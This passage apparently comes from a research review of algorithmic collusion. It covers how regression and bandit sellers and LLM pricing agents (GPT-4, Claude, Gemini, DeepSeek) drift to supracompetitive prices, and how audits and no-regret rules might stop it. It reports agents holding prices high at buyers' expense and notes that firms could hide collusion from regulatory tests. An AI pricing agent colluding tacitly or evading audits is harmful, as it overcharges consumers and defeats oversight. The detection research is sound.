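Each shop's regression estimates demand as 12 − 1.5p, which makes 4 the most profitable price. Both shops charge 4 and sell 6 units, as the regression predicts. Every later round adds the same data point and leaves the estimate unchanged, so the price stays at 4, although either shop could earn slightly more by charging 3.50.

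Baek and colleagues report that Cooper and colleagues built short histories of this kind for a range of target prices. Their sellers did not deliberately experiment. The result shows which prices can last, but not which ones a market is likely to reach.

### How independent sellers come to move together

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) simulated two sellers whose algorithms experimented with prices. Both used UCB (upper confidence bound), which tracks the average profit from each price, adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and charges the price with the highest total. Neither algorithm used the rival's prices.

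The competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80. After 2 million rounds, which would take 57 years if sellers set a price every 15 minutes, the sellers charged about 0.75 when profits contained little random noise and 0.47 when profits contained a lot. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 69 percent of simulations with little noise and 3 percent of those with the most noise.

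UCB chooses at random only to break ties, so two copies that receive the same profits make the same choices. When one copy tests a new price, the other does too, so each measures the effect of a joint price change instead of its own. Noise gives the copies different profit data, so their price tests no longer coincide. When Hansen and colleagues switched to an algorithm that picks a random price 1 percent of the time, prices stayed near 0.41 at every noise level.

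The earlier example, in which two sellers earn 10 each at the high price and 6 each at the low one, shows why. If the rival always matches the agent's choice, the agent compares 10 with 6 and prefers the high price. If the rival chooses independently, the low price earns 4 more. The high price looks better only if the rival is at least 50 percentage points more likely to choose it in rounds when the agent does than in rounds when the agent doesn't.

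*The Illusion of Collusion* extends the analysis to classes of algorithms in a two-price market. High prices always emerge when both agents use the same deterministic algorithm, but they never last if both agents keep choosing at random some of the time. If the randomness fades, either outcome can occur, depending on how often the agents happen to make the same choice. Firms have a reason to let the randomness fade because random prices reduce their profit.

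High prices were rare in the simulations by Bichler and colleagues. They tested four common algorithms that ignore rivals' prices, including UCB, under several demand models and for both identical and unequal firms. Most reached the competitive price within a few rounds. The strongest results for UCB depend on matched algorithms and almost noiseless profits, and competing sellers may seldom have both.

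### Starting prices that were never coordinated

Baek and colleagues found high prices without matched experiments or noiseless sales. Their firms first charge random prices, independently of each other. Then, in every round, each firm refits its demand curve to its whole history and charges the price that looks best.

Suppose the two shops begin with 50 rounds of prices that are unrelated to each other, average 2 and have a standard deviation of 0.1. Their sales contain no noise. The first regression is correct and gives a price of 3, the best reply to 2. Because both shops had been charging too little, they both jump to 3 in the same round. This joint move is much larger than the earlier variation, and the next regressions give prices of 3.99, 4.66 and 4.84, on the way to 5.

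If the early prices average 4 instead, the first recommendation is 3.50. Both shops drop their prices together, which also makes the prices look linked, so the next recommendations rise to 3.79 and 3.83. The less the early prices varied, the closer the price settles to the starting average of 4. In the limiting case that Baek and colleagues solved, firms that start below the competitive price end at the monopoly price.

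High prices are guaranteed if every firm's average starting price is above its best reply to the others' average, or if every firm's is below it. With two firms, this condition holds for at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages. Final prices are closer to the competitive level when the firms' starting prices vary more independently.

Baek and colleagues also simulated a rental market, a type of market in which RealPage's demand models are at issue. They used 801 representative rental homes in Boston and treated each as a separate firm. Rents rose above the competitive benchmark within five rounds of automated pricing, and most of the increase came within 50. In a longer run of 450 rounds, the median rent ended above the benchmark for most starting levels. The benchmark was the observed rents, which the researchers assumed to be competitive, so the simulation can't show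 whether Boston's tenants were already overpaying.

In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, high prices recur but don't last. Each firm estimates how its rival's price moves with its own, while small random shocks keep changing both prices. The shocks are independent, but occasionally they move both prices together for a while. Each firm then infers that its rival follows its price, so it expects to lose fewer sales by raising it. Both firms raise their prices, which seems to confirm the inference, and prices climb quickly to the monopoly level. Once they stop rising, they no longer move together, and the independent shocks bring them back down.

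The competitive price is the only stable steady state in this model. These episodes don't occur when firms always treat the rival's price as fixed, and they disappear as the number of firms grows. But a firm that uses the data to choose between the two models of its rival ends up relying on the one in which the rival reacts.

### When sellers experiment on the same schedule

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers who never stop experimenting. Each seller tries prices slightly above or below its current one, estimates demand using only the latest batch of data, and moves its price towards the best price under that estimate. Under their conditions on demand, the starting price has no lasting effect, and the outcome depends on whether the sellers' experiments coincide.

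Suppose each shop switches between a normal and a raised price, and its rival charges the raised price in 75 percent of the rounds when the shop does and 25 percent of the rounds when it doesn't. Then k is 0.5, and the price settles at 4 and stays there as long as the experiments remain correlated.

Light and Wang describe how this could happen without coordination. Sellers may use the same repricing software, which updates many clients' prices on a common schedule. Amazon limits how often software can send it requests, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches. Repricing tools on Amazon also often reset prices at night.

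Independent experiments bring the price back to the competitive level. Data on all rivals' prices do the same, even if the experiments are correlated, because each seller can then separate the effect of its own price on sales from the effect of its rivals' prices. Data on only some rivals' prices may push prices below the competitive level. In one of Light and Wang's examples, small sellers track a large one but not each other. All the experiments are positively correlated, but once the regression accounts for the large seller's price, the small sellers' remaining price changes tend to go in opposite directions. The small sellers then overestimate how sensitive buyers are to price, and prices fall.

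### Whether fresh experiments correct the mistake

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, compare price experiments that fade with ones that continue. They call a seller oblivious if its demand model leaves out rivals' prices and informed if the model includes them. All sellers keep their full history and add independent random changes to the recommended price.

If oblivious sellers' price experiments shrink over time, their average prices settle at a level that depends on chance. When two simulated sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price. Wu and Zeevi describe these high prices as "failures to learn". When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered near the competitive level. If the experiments stay the same size, prices converge to the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi proved this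 for experiments that are strong relative to the bias, and their simulations converged even when that condition failed by a wide margin.

The correction may be slow if a developer starts from a long market record. Suppose the record covers 1,000 rounds in which the two shops' prices moved together with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both shops now add independent experiments with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each new round contributes one twenty-fifth as much price variation as an old one, so k takes 25,000 rounds to fall from 1 to 0.5, or nearly three years at one price an hour. Even then, the regression would still support a price of 4. Prices also fall together during this period, which adds more shared movement and slows the correction further. Larger price experiments or dropping the old record would speed it up.

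A single new round of testing may not stop firms from overcharging. Baek and colleagues showed that in a two-firm market, wherever prices settle, firms that independently test nearby prices and then return to the same method will overcharge again.

Adding the rival's price to the regression helps only if the two prices have sometimes moved apart. If they never have, demand of 10 − p, 10 − 2p + r and 10 − 3p + 2r all fit the data equally well. No statistical method can distinguish them without new data, which one shop can produce by changing its price while the other's stays the same.

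A shop has good reason to learn the true demand. Suppose it does, while its rival still believes that each price increase of 1 reduces sales by only one unit and adjusts only the level of its demand line to fit its actual sales. The informed shop's price then settles at 3.64 and its rival's at 4.55. The informed shop earns 26.4 a round, up from 25, while its rival's profit falls to 20.7. Wu and Zeevi conclude that a seller does better to be informed whatever its rivals do. Their comparison assumes that oblivious sellers never stop experimenting, because each wants to learn more than the others. Two sellers whose experiments fade together can both earn more than under competition, and may see no reason to look for a mistake.

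A KL penalty that keeps the agent near the recorded prices could prolong an error in its demand estimate by discouraging the large, independent price changes that would correct it.

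## Experiments with language models as sellers

Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with a table of numbers, a language model has already learned from text that includes business advice, economics textbooks and news stories about price wars, so it can name a plausible price for a market it has no data on. Its prompt, the text it receives before each decision, may add the market's price history. Existing pricing habits can therefore carry over to a new seller through its training or its prompt, even if nobody deliberately built an imitation prior. Some firms already use such tools for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

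### One market, two prompts

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They chose it because it found the most profitable price in all three trials as a monopolist, while GPT-3.5, two Claude models and Llama 2 never did.

They then put two GPT-4 agents in the two-firm market of Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds. Before each decision, an agent received its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It also received both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was software. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

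The researchers tested two versions of the prompt in 21 runs each. In the first, they told agents to explore, but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a lower price than the rival's usually sells more. Both versions led to supracompetitive prices. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the second prompt charged 1.69 on average, almost exactly the price in the two-shop town, and their profits gave a Δ of about 0.55. Agents with the first prompt charged considerably more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their profits were close to the monopoly level.

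When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first prompt whether undercutting usually sells more, the agents answered yes in all 20 trials. The reminder about lower prices therefore can't have given the agents new information, but the wording seems to have changed how they used what they knew. The first prompt works a little like a KL penalty because it discourages experiments that might lose money, although it doesn't tie the agent to any recorded seller.

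When the two firms used different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the second prompt charged less and earned more. A firm that knew this would have reason to choose the more aggressive wording. Random changes in demand and a difference in product quality did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

The effect of the prompt's wording carries over to another model better than the price level does. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. The first prompt again led to higher prices, which exceeded the competitive level in 76 percent of runs. With the second prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

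In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the first prompt with GPT-5.2, a model released two months earlier that reasons at length before it answers. Its average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Average profits were only 43 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, because prices that are too high or too far apart reduce profits. Two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would have earned far more.

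### Whether fear of price wars keeps prices up

Judging by GPT-4's notes, the agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences the agents wrote as plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from runs with the first prompt.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the sentences in an agent's plan affect its prices. They returned each run to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and had it set a price again. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both tests erased the same notes, so the difference of nearly 0.08 must come from the sentences. That difference is about a sixth of the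 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

The test shows that a written fear of price wars can raise prices, but not how much of the original overcharge came from that fear, which the agents rarely mentioned.

Fish and colleagues also measured how the agents responded to each other. If a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one round, an agent with the first prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next. With the second prompt, it charged only about 0.002 less. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so a response built up over several rounds but remained small.

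Suppose a shop in the two-shop town permanently cut its price from 1.70 to 1.57, and its rival reacted like an agent with the first prompt. The rival would eventually charge about 1.67, and the first shop would then earn 0.310 a round, up from 0.304 before the cut. By this estimate, the retaliation is too weak to lock in the high price. But the estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and agents might respond more strongly to a large, deliberate cut.

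### Sellers with different aims, data or software

Two copies of one model may keep prices high unusually easily. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this in the same market with a small open-source version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step. The prompt stated how much the agent should value future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the two prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

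| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both patient, one a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 1.51 | 2% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |

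(Runs against Q-learners never settled, so their figures are averages of the lower of the two prices in the last round.)

Differences in patience, data and software reduced the overcharge, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

In a check that ran each pairing five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the same differences between agents helped buyers less. Two patient agents charged 2.31, above the monopoly price of 1.92. Making one of them short-sighted lowered the average price to 2.00, and hiding the rival's past prices from one lowered it to 2.09. Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion, but two firms that both charge 2.31 earn 0.240 each, whereas at 2.00 they earn 0.333 each, almost the monopoly profit. The difference between the agents may therefore have helped the sellers by lowering a price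 that was too high to maximize their profits.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers, and concluded that five couldn't sustain high prices. They compared every market with 1.47, however, which is the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, as in Lee's market, the competitive price is lower and the monopoly price higher:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Position between competitive (0) and monopoly (1) price |
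|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

With three sellers, the price reached the monopoly level exactly. With four, the overcharge was 23 percent, not the reported 11, and with five it was about 15 percent, not 3. The 15 percent figure is probably too low, since it uses the lowest of the five prices in the last round. Adding sellers brought prices down, but five sellers were not enough to make them competitive.

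### Mixing models from different companies

In September 2026, Lee tested the cheapest current models from four companies, with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, again with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times.

| Sellers | Average price, last 50 rounds | Δ | Runs in which prices settled |
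|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The market, the prompt and the information were the same for all four models, so the differences between the first four rows come from the models. Mixing models in a market did not reliably lower prices. Gemini and Claude earned more together than either did in a single-model market, and two Gemini sellers raised the price in a market they shared with DeepSeek. Only the market with one seller from each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market. The estimates for the other mixtures are too uncertain to rely on individually.

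Mentioning price wars more often wasn't associated with higher prices here. DeepSeek mentioned them in 53 percent of its decisions and Claude in only 4 percent, yet prices were much higher in Claude's markets. Trying to avoid price wars may explain some of GPT-4's behaviour, but it can't be the general reason language models charge too much.

Retaliation did not protect the high prices either. After round 30, Gemini lowered its own price in response to only 22 percent of new undercuts, and Claude to only 18 percent. DeepSeek earned more when it charged a few cents less than Gemini, and Gemini usually did not cut its price in response. A larger cut could have gained a seller much more. If three sellers hold the monopoly price and the fourth cuts to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. Prices stayed high because the sellers stopped looking for more profitable ones, so the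 prices were not locked in under the strict definition.

### The first price, before any history

An agent's opening price shows the model's prior most clearly, because the agent has no history to react to. In Lee's experiment, the agent also had to state its price before writing any plan. Gemini opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases and Claude at 2.50 in all 220. DeepSeek averaged 2.74 and GPT 1.87, with wide variation.

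Every average opening price except GPT's is well above the monopoly price, but these prices may be poor evidence of what the models have learned from real sellers. The prompt gave a unit cost of 1 and allowed prices from 0 to 5. Claude's 2.50 is the midpoint of the permitted range, and Gemini's 3.00 is the midpoint between the cost and the maximum, so the models may simply have chosen midpoints. Changing the maximum price would test this. If the opening prices moved with it, they would reflect the prompt and not a learned idea of what sellers charge.

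The starting price can still matter a lot. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00 throughout, and each firm earned 0.034 a round, less than half its competitive profit. A firm that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 0.49 in that round, 14 times as much. Yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A profit-seeking cartel would not choose this price, so the agents' failure to leave it looks like inertia.

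In the other runs, prices fell and then stabilized. Profit levels in rounds 51 to 100 predicted those in rounds 151 to 200 well, especially in Claude's markets, where the rank correlation was 0.98. Early market outcomes can therefore last, at least over 200 rounds.

### What the price history adds

The form of the price history also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mostly studied a more competitive market, in which the products are identical, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and competition drives the price nearly down to cost. Agents that saw the full list of past prices, including the rival's, and set a new price every round still kept prices high. Agents that received a summary of past results and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds ended up pricing close to cost.

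These two set-ups differ in several ways, so the researchers changed one feature at a time in the market with differentiated products. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Having the agent choose a probability for each price instead of a single price made little difference. The agents discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes when they saw full histories and the rival's prices, but in only 3 to 6 percent when they saw summaries and no rival prices. Each variant had five runs, and results varied widely, so the ranking of the features is more reliable than the size of their effects.

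This fits the result of Keppo and colleagues for the seller that couldn't see its rival's past prices. Seeing those prices seems to help agents keep prices high. But in the experiments by Fish, Lee, Keppo and their colleagues, the price record starts out empty, and the agents fill it with their own prices. The experiments therefore show how the models set prices when they inherit no price history, but not whether they would continue an overcharge that earlier sellers had established.

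In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied markets with five buyers and five sellers, all run by GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the first round's offers could shape a whole session, they drew every session's opening offers at random from the same narrow ranges. This kept the opening offers from distorting their comparisons, but it also means the experiment can't show how the effects of high and low starting prices differ.

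A more direct experiment would give the same model an invented record of 100 rounds, with both shops charging 1.70 in one version and 1.47 in the other. If the agents stayed near the price in their record, the record would be causing the overcharge. If both groups moved to the same price, the model's training or the prompt's instructions would matter more than the record. A third version could include past price cuts and the rival's responses, to test whether agents also copy retaliation.

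Instructions can also give sellers a common way of pricing without any record. In Tian (2026), *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, a language model used the results of simulated markets to repeatedly rewrite the instructions shared by two competing agents. Total profit didn't change significantly, but prices became steadier and each firm's profit came closer to its monopoly level. The instructions also worked in markets that the rewriting model had not seen. A vendor that tuned one prompt for all its clients might produce a similar effect.

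### Habit, recall or reasoning

A model may set a high price because of a pattern it learned in training, because it recalls a particular published result, or because it reasons during the experiment that undercutting would backfire. These explanations predict different behaviour when the market changes, but most of the experiments can't distinguish between them. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether their agents reason or recall what they have read, because buyers pay the same price either way.

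Researchers have published the same market, with the same costs and benchmark prices, many times since 2020, so a model could recognise it and reproduce the monopoly price, 1.92, from its training data. Fish and colleagues partly guarded against this by multiplying all prices and costs by 3.2 or 10 in two thirds of their runs. Keppo and colleagues used unfamiliar numbers in a preliminary test, where the model found the right price in most trials, but they gave it the demand formula. Their main experiments used the standard numbers.

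The agents' response to instructions about patience suggests that habit doesn't fully explain their high prices. DeepSeek-R1 charged 1.80 when told to value the future and 1.47 when told to ignore it (a discount factor of zero), a drop that a fixed habit would not have produced. Fish and colleagues, however, found no such effect when they told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.69 with or without that instruction, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often with it. The results may differ because telling an agent to ignore the future is a much stronger instruction than telling it to prefer early profit.

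GPT-5-mini's behaviour looks more like a product of its training text. When Keppo and colleagues told both agents to ignore the future, the agents charged 1.05 on average, barely above cost. Either could have more than tripled its profit in a single round by raising its price to 1.33. In textbooks, sellers of identical products end up charging their cost, and GPT-5-mini may have applied that result to a market where it doesn't hold. If so, a prior from training can lower prices as well as raise them.

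Lee's Claude sellers kept prices high with reasoning switched off, so long reasoning isn't necessary for high prices. The GPT-5.2 results show that long reasoning doesn't reliably prevent them either.

### How far the results carry over to real markets

Whether language models keep prices high depends on the algorithm the rival uses. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model that saw full histories with a conventional algorithm that used the rival's price to calculate what each possible price would have earned. The algorithm priced one or two steps below the language model and took 71 percent of the joint profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell. Language models did better against four common, slower-learning algorithms. Working from summaries, they earned 71 to 72 percent of the joint profit over 2,000 rounds,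 mostly by undercutting the algorithms. Firms may therefore adopt language models to compete better, and prices may rise only once their rivals adopt them too.

All these markets are much simpler than real ones. Each firm sells one product, costs never change, and buyers follow a fixed formula. A rival's price cuts are harder to detect when sales also vary for other reasons, as Stigler argued. But many online sellers can see their rivals' prices, and language models kept prices highest when they could see them too.

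Sensitivity to prompts makes it hard to predict what a particular firm's agent will do. Changing two sentences in the prompt moved GPT-4 from moderate overcharging to nearly monopoly profits, and moved DeepSeek-V3.1's prices from one side of the competitive level to the other. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a firm's prices could change after an update even if its instructions stay the same.

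The experiments are also short. If sellers set one price an hour, 300 rounds last less than two weeks. Prices that hold for that long could still fall once a manager notices poor sales or a rival tries a deep discount.

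## Ways to detect and prevent inherited high prices

Detection and prevention naturally start with the training data, because an agent can't copy a price level or a pattern of retaliation that the data don't contain.

### Choosing and editing the training data

A developer could train the agent only on records from competitive markets. In the two-seller example, this works if the training keeps the prior's weight on the conditional strategy (price high until undercut, then low forever) below the 0.25 threshold. This is a prediction from the model, not an experimental result. But the developer has to know that the market was competitive, and can't tell this from a price log. Even an agent cloned from competitive sellers may learn to match price cuts, which protects a high price.

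Luo and colleagues ran a related test, but their starting policies came from self-learning agents, not market records. They sorted trained policies by how much they had colluded in training, then had them keep learning against new opponents. Averaged over ten kinds of opponent, fast learners' profits were 39 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level when they started from the least collusive policies, and 41 percent when they started from collusive ones. Some of that profit may have come from undercutting rivals, but a more competitive start made little difference to what these agents earned. Earlier collusion seemed to affect language models more. Those that had colluded more in earlier games tended to keep prices high, or raise them again, even after a rival had exploited them.

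A developer could also delete price levels from the training data and keep only relative moves, such as "one step below the rival". The clone then can't learn that sellers in this town charge 1.70, but it can still learn to match its rival, and would then charge 1.70 if the surviving shop does. Banerjee's agents chose only among such moves and still kept prices high.

Removing the agent's reactions to rivals' prices would probably do more to prevent lock-in. A clone trained without those prices may start at 1.70, but it won't have learned to retaliate against price cuts, so a rival can profitably undercut it. The developer would still need rivals' prices to estimate demand, because leaving them out of that estimate can raise prices.

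### Lowering the penalty over time

Lowering λ reliably removes a copied price only if the agent considers just the current round's profit. When Gemp and colleagues reduced λ almost to zero, their players ended up cooperating slightly more than the people they had copied.

A standard learning rule called multiplicative weights shows how quickly this can happen. After each round, the agent works out what every price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and gives more weight to the prices that would have earned more. If the weights start at the prior's probabilities, the probability of price a after t rounds is proportional to

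p<sub>0</sub>(a) e<sup>η[v<sub>1</sub>(a) + … + v<sub>t</sub>(a)]</sup>

where v<sub>t</sub>(a) is what price a would have earned in round t, and η is the learning rate. This is the earlier formula for an agent with a KL penalty, with average past profit in place of expected profit and λ equal to 1/(ηt). Following the rule therefore amounts to lowering λ as the rounds go by.

In the two-seller example, the low price earns 4 more in every round. Even if the prior gives the high price a probability of 0.999, an agent with η = 0.005 favors the low price after about 345 rounds, or about two weeks if it sets one price an hour. The method fails if the prior gives the low price zero probability, and it needs a good estimate of what untried prices would have earned.

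### Learning rules that resist collusion

Researchers classify rules like this one by their regret. A seller's regret is the extra profit per round it would have made by charging the best single price in hindsight throughout, with its rivals' prices unchanged. If both shops charged 1.70 all year, each earned 0.304 a round but could have earned 0.321 by charging 1.57, so its regret is 0.017. This calculation leaves out retaliation, so a seller at a locked-in price has regret even though cutting that price would be unprofitable. A no-regret algorithm's average regret shrinks to zero over time, whatever its rivals do.

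In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) ran two common no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, in the market studied by Calvano and colleagues. Prices converged to the competitive level. But Nisan and Zerah also proved that some no-regret algorithms can reach arbitrarily high prices.

Their proof uses a market in which costs are zero, buyers always buy from one of two sellers, and the competitive price is 2. Suppose that both sellers charge 10 in 99 rounds out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. Each earns an average of 9.95 a round. If one seller instead charged the best single price in every round, about 993, it would win almost every buyer when its rival charged 1,000 and almost none when its rival charged 10, and it would earn an average of only 9.92. Neither seller therefore has any regret, although prices are always at least five times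 the competitive level.

A stricter measure, swap regret (or calibrated regret), detects this. For each price the seller used, it measures how much more the seller would have earned by switching to one other price in all the rounds where it charged that price. Here, replacing 10 with 8.05 would have raised profit in those rounds from 5 to about 7.05.

Nisan and Zerah proved that prices become competitive if both sellers use "domination-avoiding" rules. A seller using such a rule almost never charges a price once another price has beaten it in nearly every past round. Sellers drop the highest prices first. Once neither seller charges those, the next-highest prices lose to lower ones in nearly every round, so sellers drop them too, and the process repeats. In nearly all rounds, both sellers end up within two steps of the competitive price on their price grid. With the 15 prices used by Calvano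 and colleagues, that means no more than about 1.55.

Multiplicative weights and all algorithms that drive swap regret to zero are domination-avoiding. Q-learning is not, because it may accept lower profits now for higher profits later. Nisan and Zerah see this as the main limit of their result, since sufficiently clever agents will also look ahead.

A fixed KL penalty also breaks the guarantee. In the single-round example with λ = 4, the agent keeps charging the high price 77 percent of the time, even though the low price beats it in every round. A penalty that fades, as in multiplicative weights, avoids this because the prior then affects only the starting odds.

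### When only some sellers use these rules

The guarantee requires both sellers to use a suitable rule. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which only one seller uses such a rule. The products are identical, costs are zero, the cheaper seller gets every customer, and prices can be anything up to 1. Competition would bring the price almost to zero.

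Suppose the second seller picks a price at random between 0 and 1 in every round. The no-regret seller wins with probability 1 − p when it charges p, so it learns to charge 0.50, and buyers pay 0.375 on average. If the second seller instead draws its prices from the distribution that maximises its own profit, buyers pay about 0.74. Both sellers profit, and the second can't be threatening the first because it never reacts to the first's prices.

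An agent kept at high prices by a strong penalty behaves much like that second seller. If one shop's agent stays at 1.70, a no-regret rival settles at 1.57. The shop at 1.70 then earns 0.235 a round, less than before but more than the 0.223 it would earn under full competition.

When one seller stops colluding, high prices are harder to sustain in larger markets. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, start with N agents that sustain a price of 1, then replace one with a person who sets prices by a no-regret strategy. In the case they constructed where the price falls least, it drops to (1 + ln N)/N, or 0.85 with two sellers and 0.33 with ten. No equilibrium keeps the price much higher, provided the replaced agent had earned no more than the median.

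If M sellers switch, the price can't stay above M/e<sup>M−1</sup> in the long run, a limit of 0.74 for two sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. This limit holds whatever the other sellers do, even if they are agents anchored to high prices. But it applies only where the cheapest seller gets every customer, which isn't the case in the two-shop town.

Collina and colleagues also found that prices can stay near 1 in a market of any size if the remaining agents know which seller has switched and adjust their strategies. They can then keep each other in line without having to punish that seller. An agent with fixed, copied reactions can't adjust like this, but one that keeps learning might.

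### Testing against a rival that undercuts

Before launch, a developer can freeze the agent and search for the rival strategy that earns the most against it. Luo and colleagues did this for their trained policies. In the two-seller example, with a discount factor of 0.8, the test would give these total profits:

| Frozen agent | Rival's best strategy | Rival's total profit | Agent's total profit |
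|---|---|---|---|
| Always prices high | Price low | 70 | 10 |
| Starts high, then matches the rival's last price | Price high | 50 | 50 |
| Prices high until undercut, then low for ever | Price high | 50 | 50 |
| Always prices low | Price low | 30 | 30 |

A firm would reject the first agent because it loses money, and would probably prefer the second or third, the two that can lock in a high price. A developer who tests only whether rivals can exploit the agent may therefore select for lock-in. When Luo and colleagues gave firms less time to adapt, there was less collusion overall, but the firms' best choices similarly shifted towards policies that colluded and also resisted undercutting.

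The test rival also has to try strategies besides one-round price cuts, which failed to expose the weaknesses of most of the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a test for regulators that also uses frozen agents. The auditor records how each agent responds to different past prices, then draws a graph showing which prices lead to which. Suppose two sellers answer any price cut with one round of low prices, then return to the high price. Every route from a price cut back to the high price then passes through the point where both price low. A measure called betweenness identifies such bottlenecks. Among Q-learners, the highest betweenness in the graph correlated strongly with Δ. A clone's graph may be harder to interpret because its responses to situations missing from its data are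 guesses.

### Auditing prices and sales

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that regulators can rely on simulated tests. An agent in use meets far more situations than a test can cover, and a firm could hide collusion from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. They propose auditing the agent's records from actual use.

For each round, the agent logs its price, its sales and the probability of choosing each possible price. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices. If the agent charges a price 1 percent of the time, for example, each sale at that price counts as 100 sales. The auditor then calculates swap regret, which is the most extra profit the seller could have made by consistently replacing each price it charged with another. A seller passes if its regret is low for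 at least one cost in the range the regulator considers plausible. The audit doesn't require the agent's code or any data from rivals.

Whether an agent anchored at 1.70 passes the audit depends on that cost range. At its true cost of 1, the shop's regret is 0.017 a round, which a sensitive enough audit would catch. But if its cost were 1.26, a price of 1.70 would be the best reply to a rival charging the same, so a regulator that considers 1.26 plausible would find no regret. In simulations for *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), Q-learners with high prices failed the audit when the cost range was narrow and passed when it was wide. The paper concludes that regulators may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in a given market.

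The audit may also need a lot of data. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result grows with the square of kP/(αr), where k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, α the lowest probability of trying any price, and r the regret the audit tolerates. To reliably fail a seller with a regret of 0.017, the audit needs an r of about 0.0085. With 15 prices up to 1.97, each tried at least 1 percent of the time, the formula gives more than 100 billion rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Real audits may need far fewer, because the formula covers the worst case. But a price of 1.70, which is 15 percent above the competitive price, leaves only a small regret to detect.

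The refined audit drops the requirement to try every price. Where the data don't show how much would have sold at a given price, the auditor assumes the amount that makes the seller's regret highest. An agent that has only ever charged 1.70 fails because it can't show that a lower price would have earned less, and one that has only ever charged 1.47 would fail for the same reason. Both would have to try other prices to pass, which a strong KL penalty discourages.

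Chassang and Ortner proposed a remedy that works while the agent is running. As Hartline and colleagues describe it, the seller attaches a monitoring program, or "pricing wrapper", to the agent so that the combined system meets a no-regret condition. The wrapper would presumably need a record of the agent's prices and profits. It couldn't let an anchored agent stay at 1.70 against a rival charging the same, because the agent's regret would never shrink. Chassang and co-authors also developed a test for competitive behaviour in procurement auctions, and it requires every firm's bidding history.

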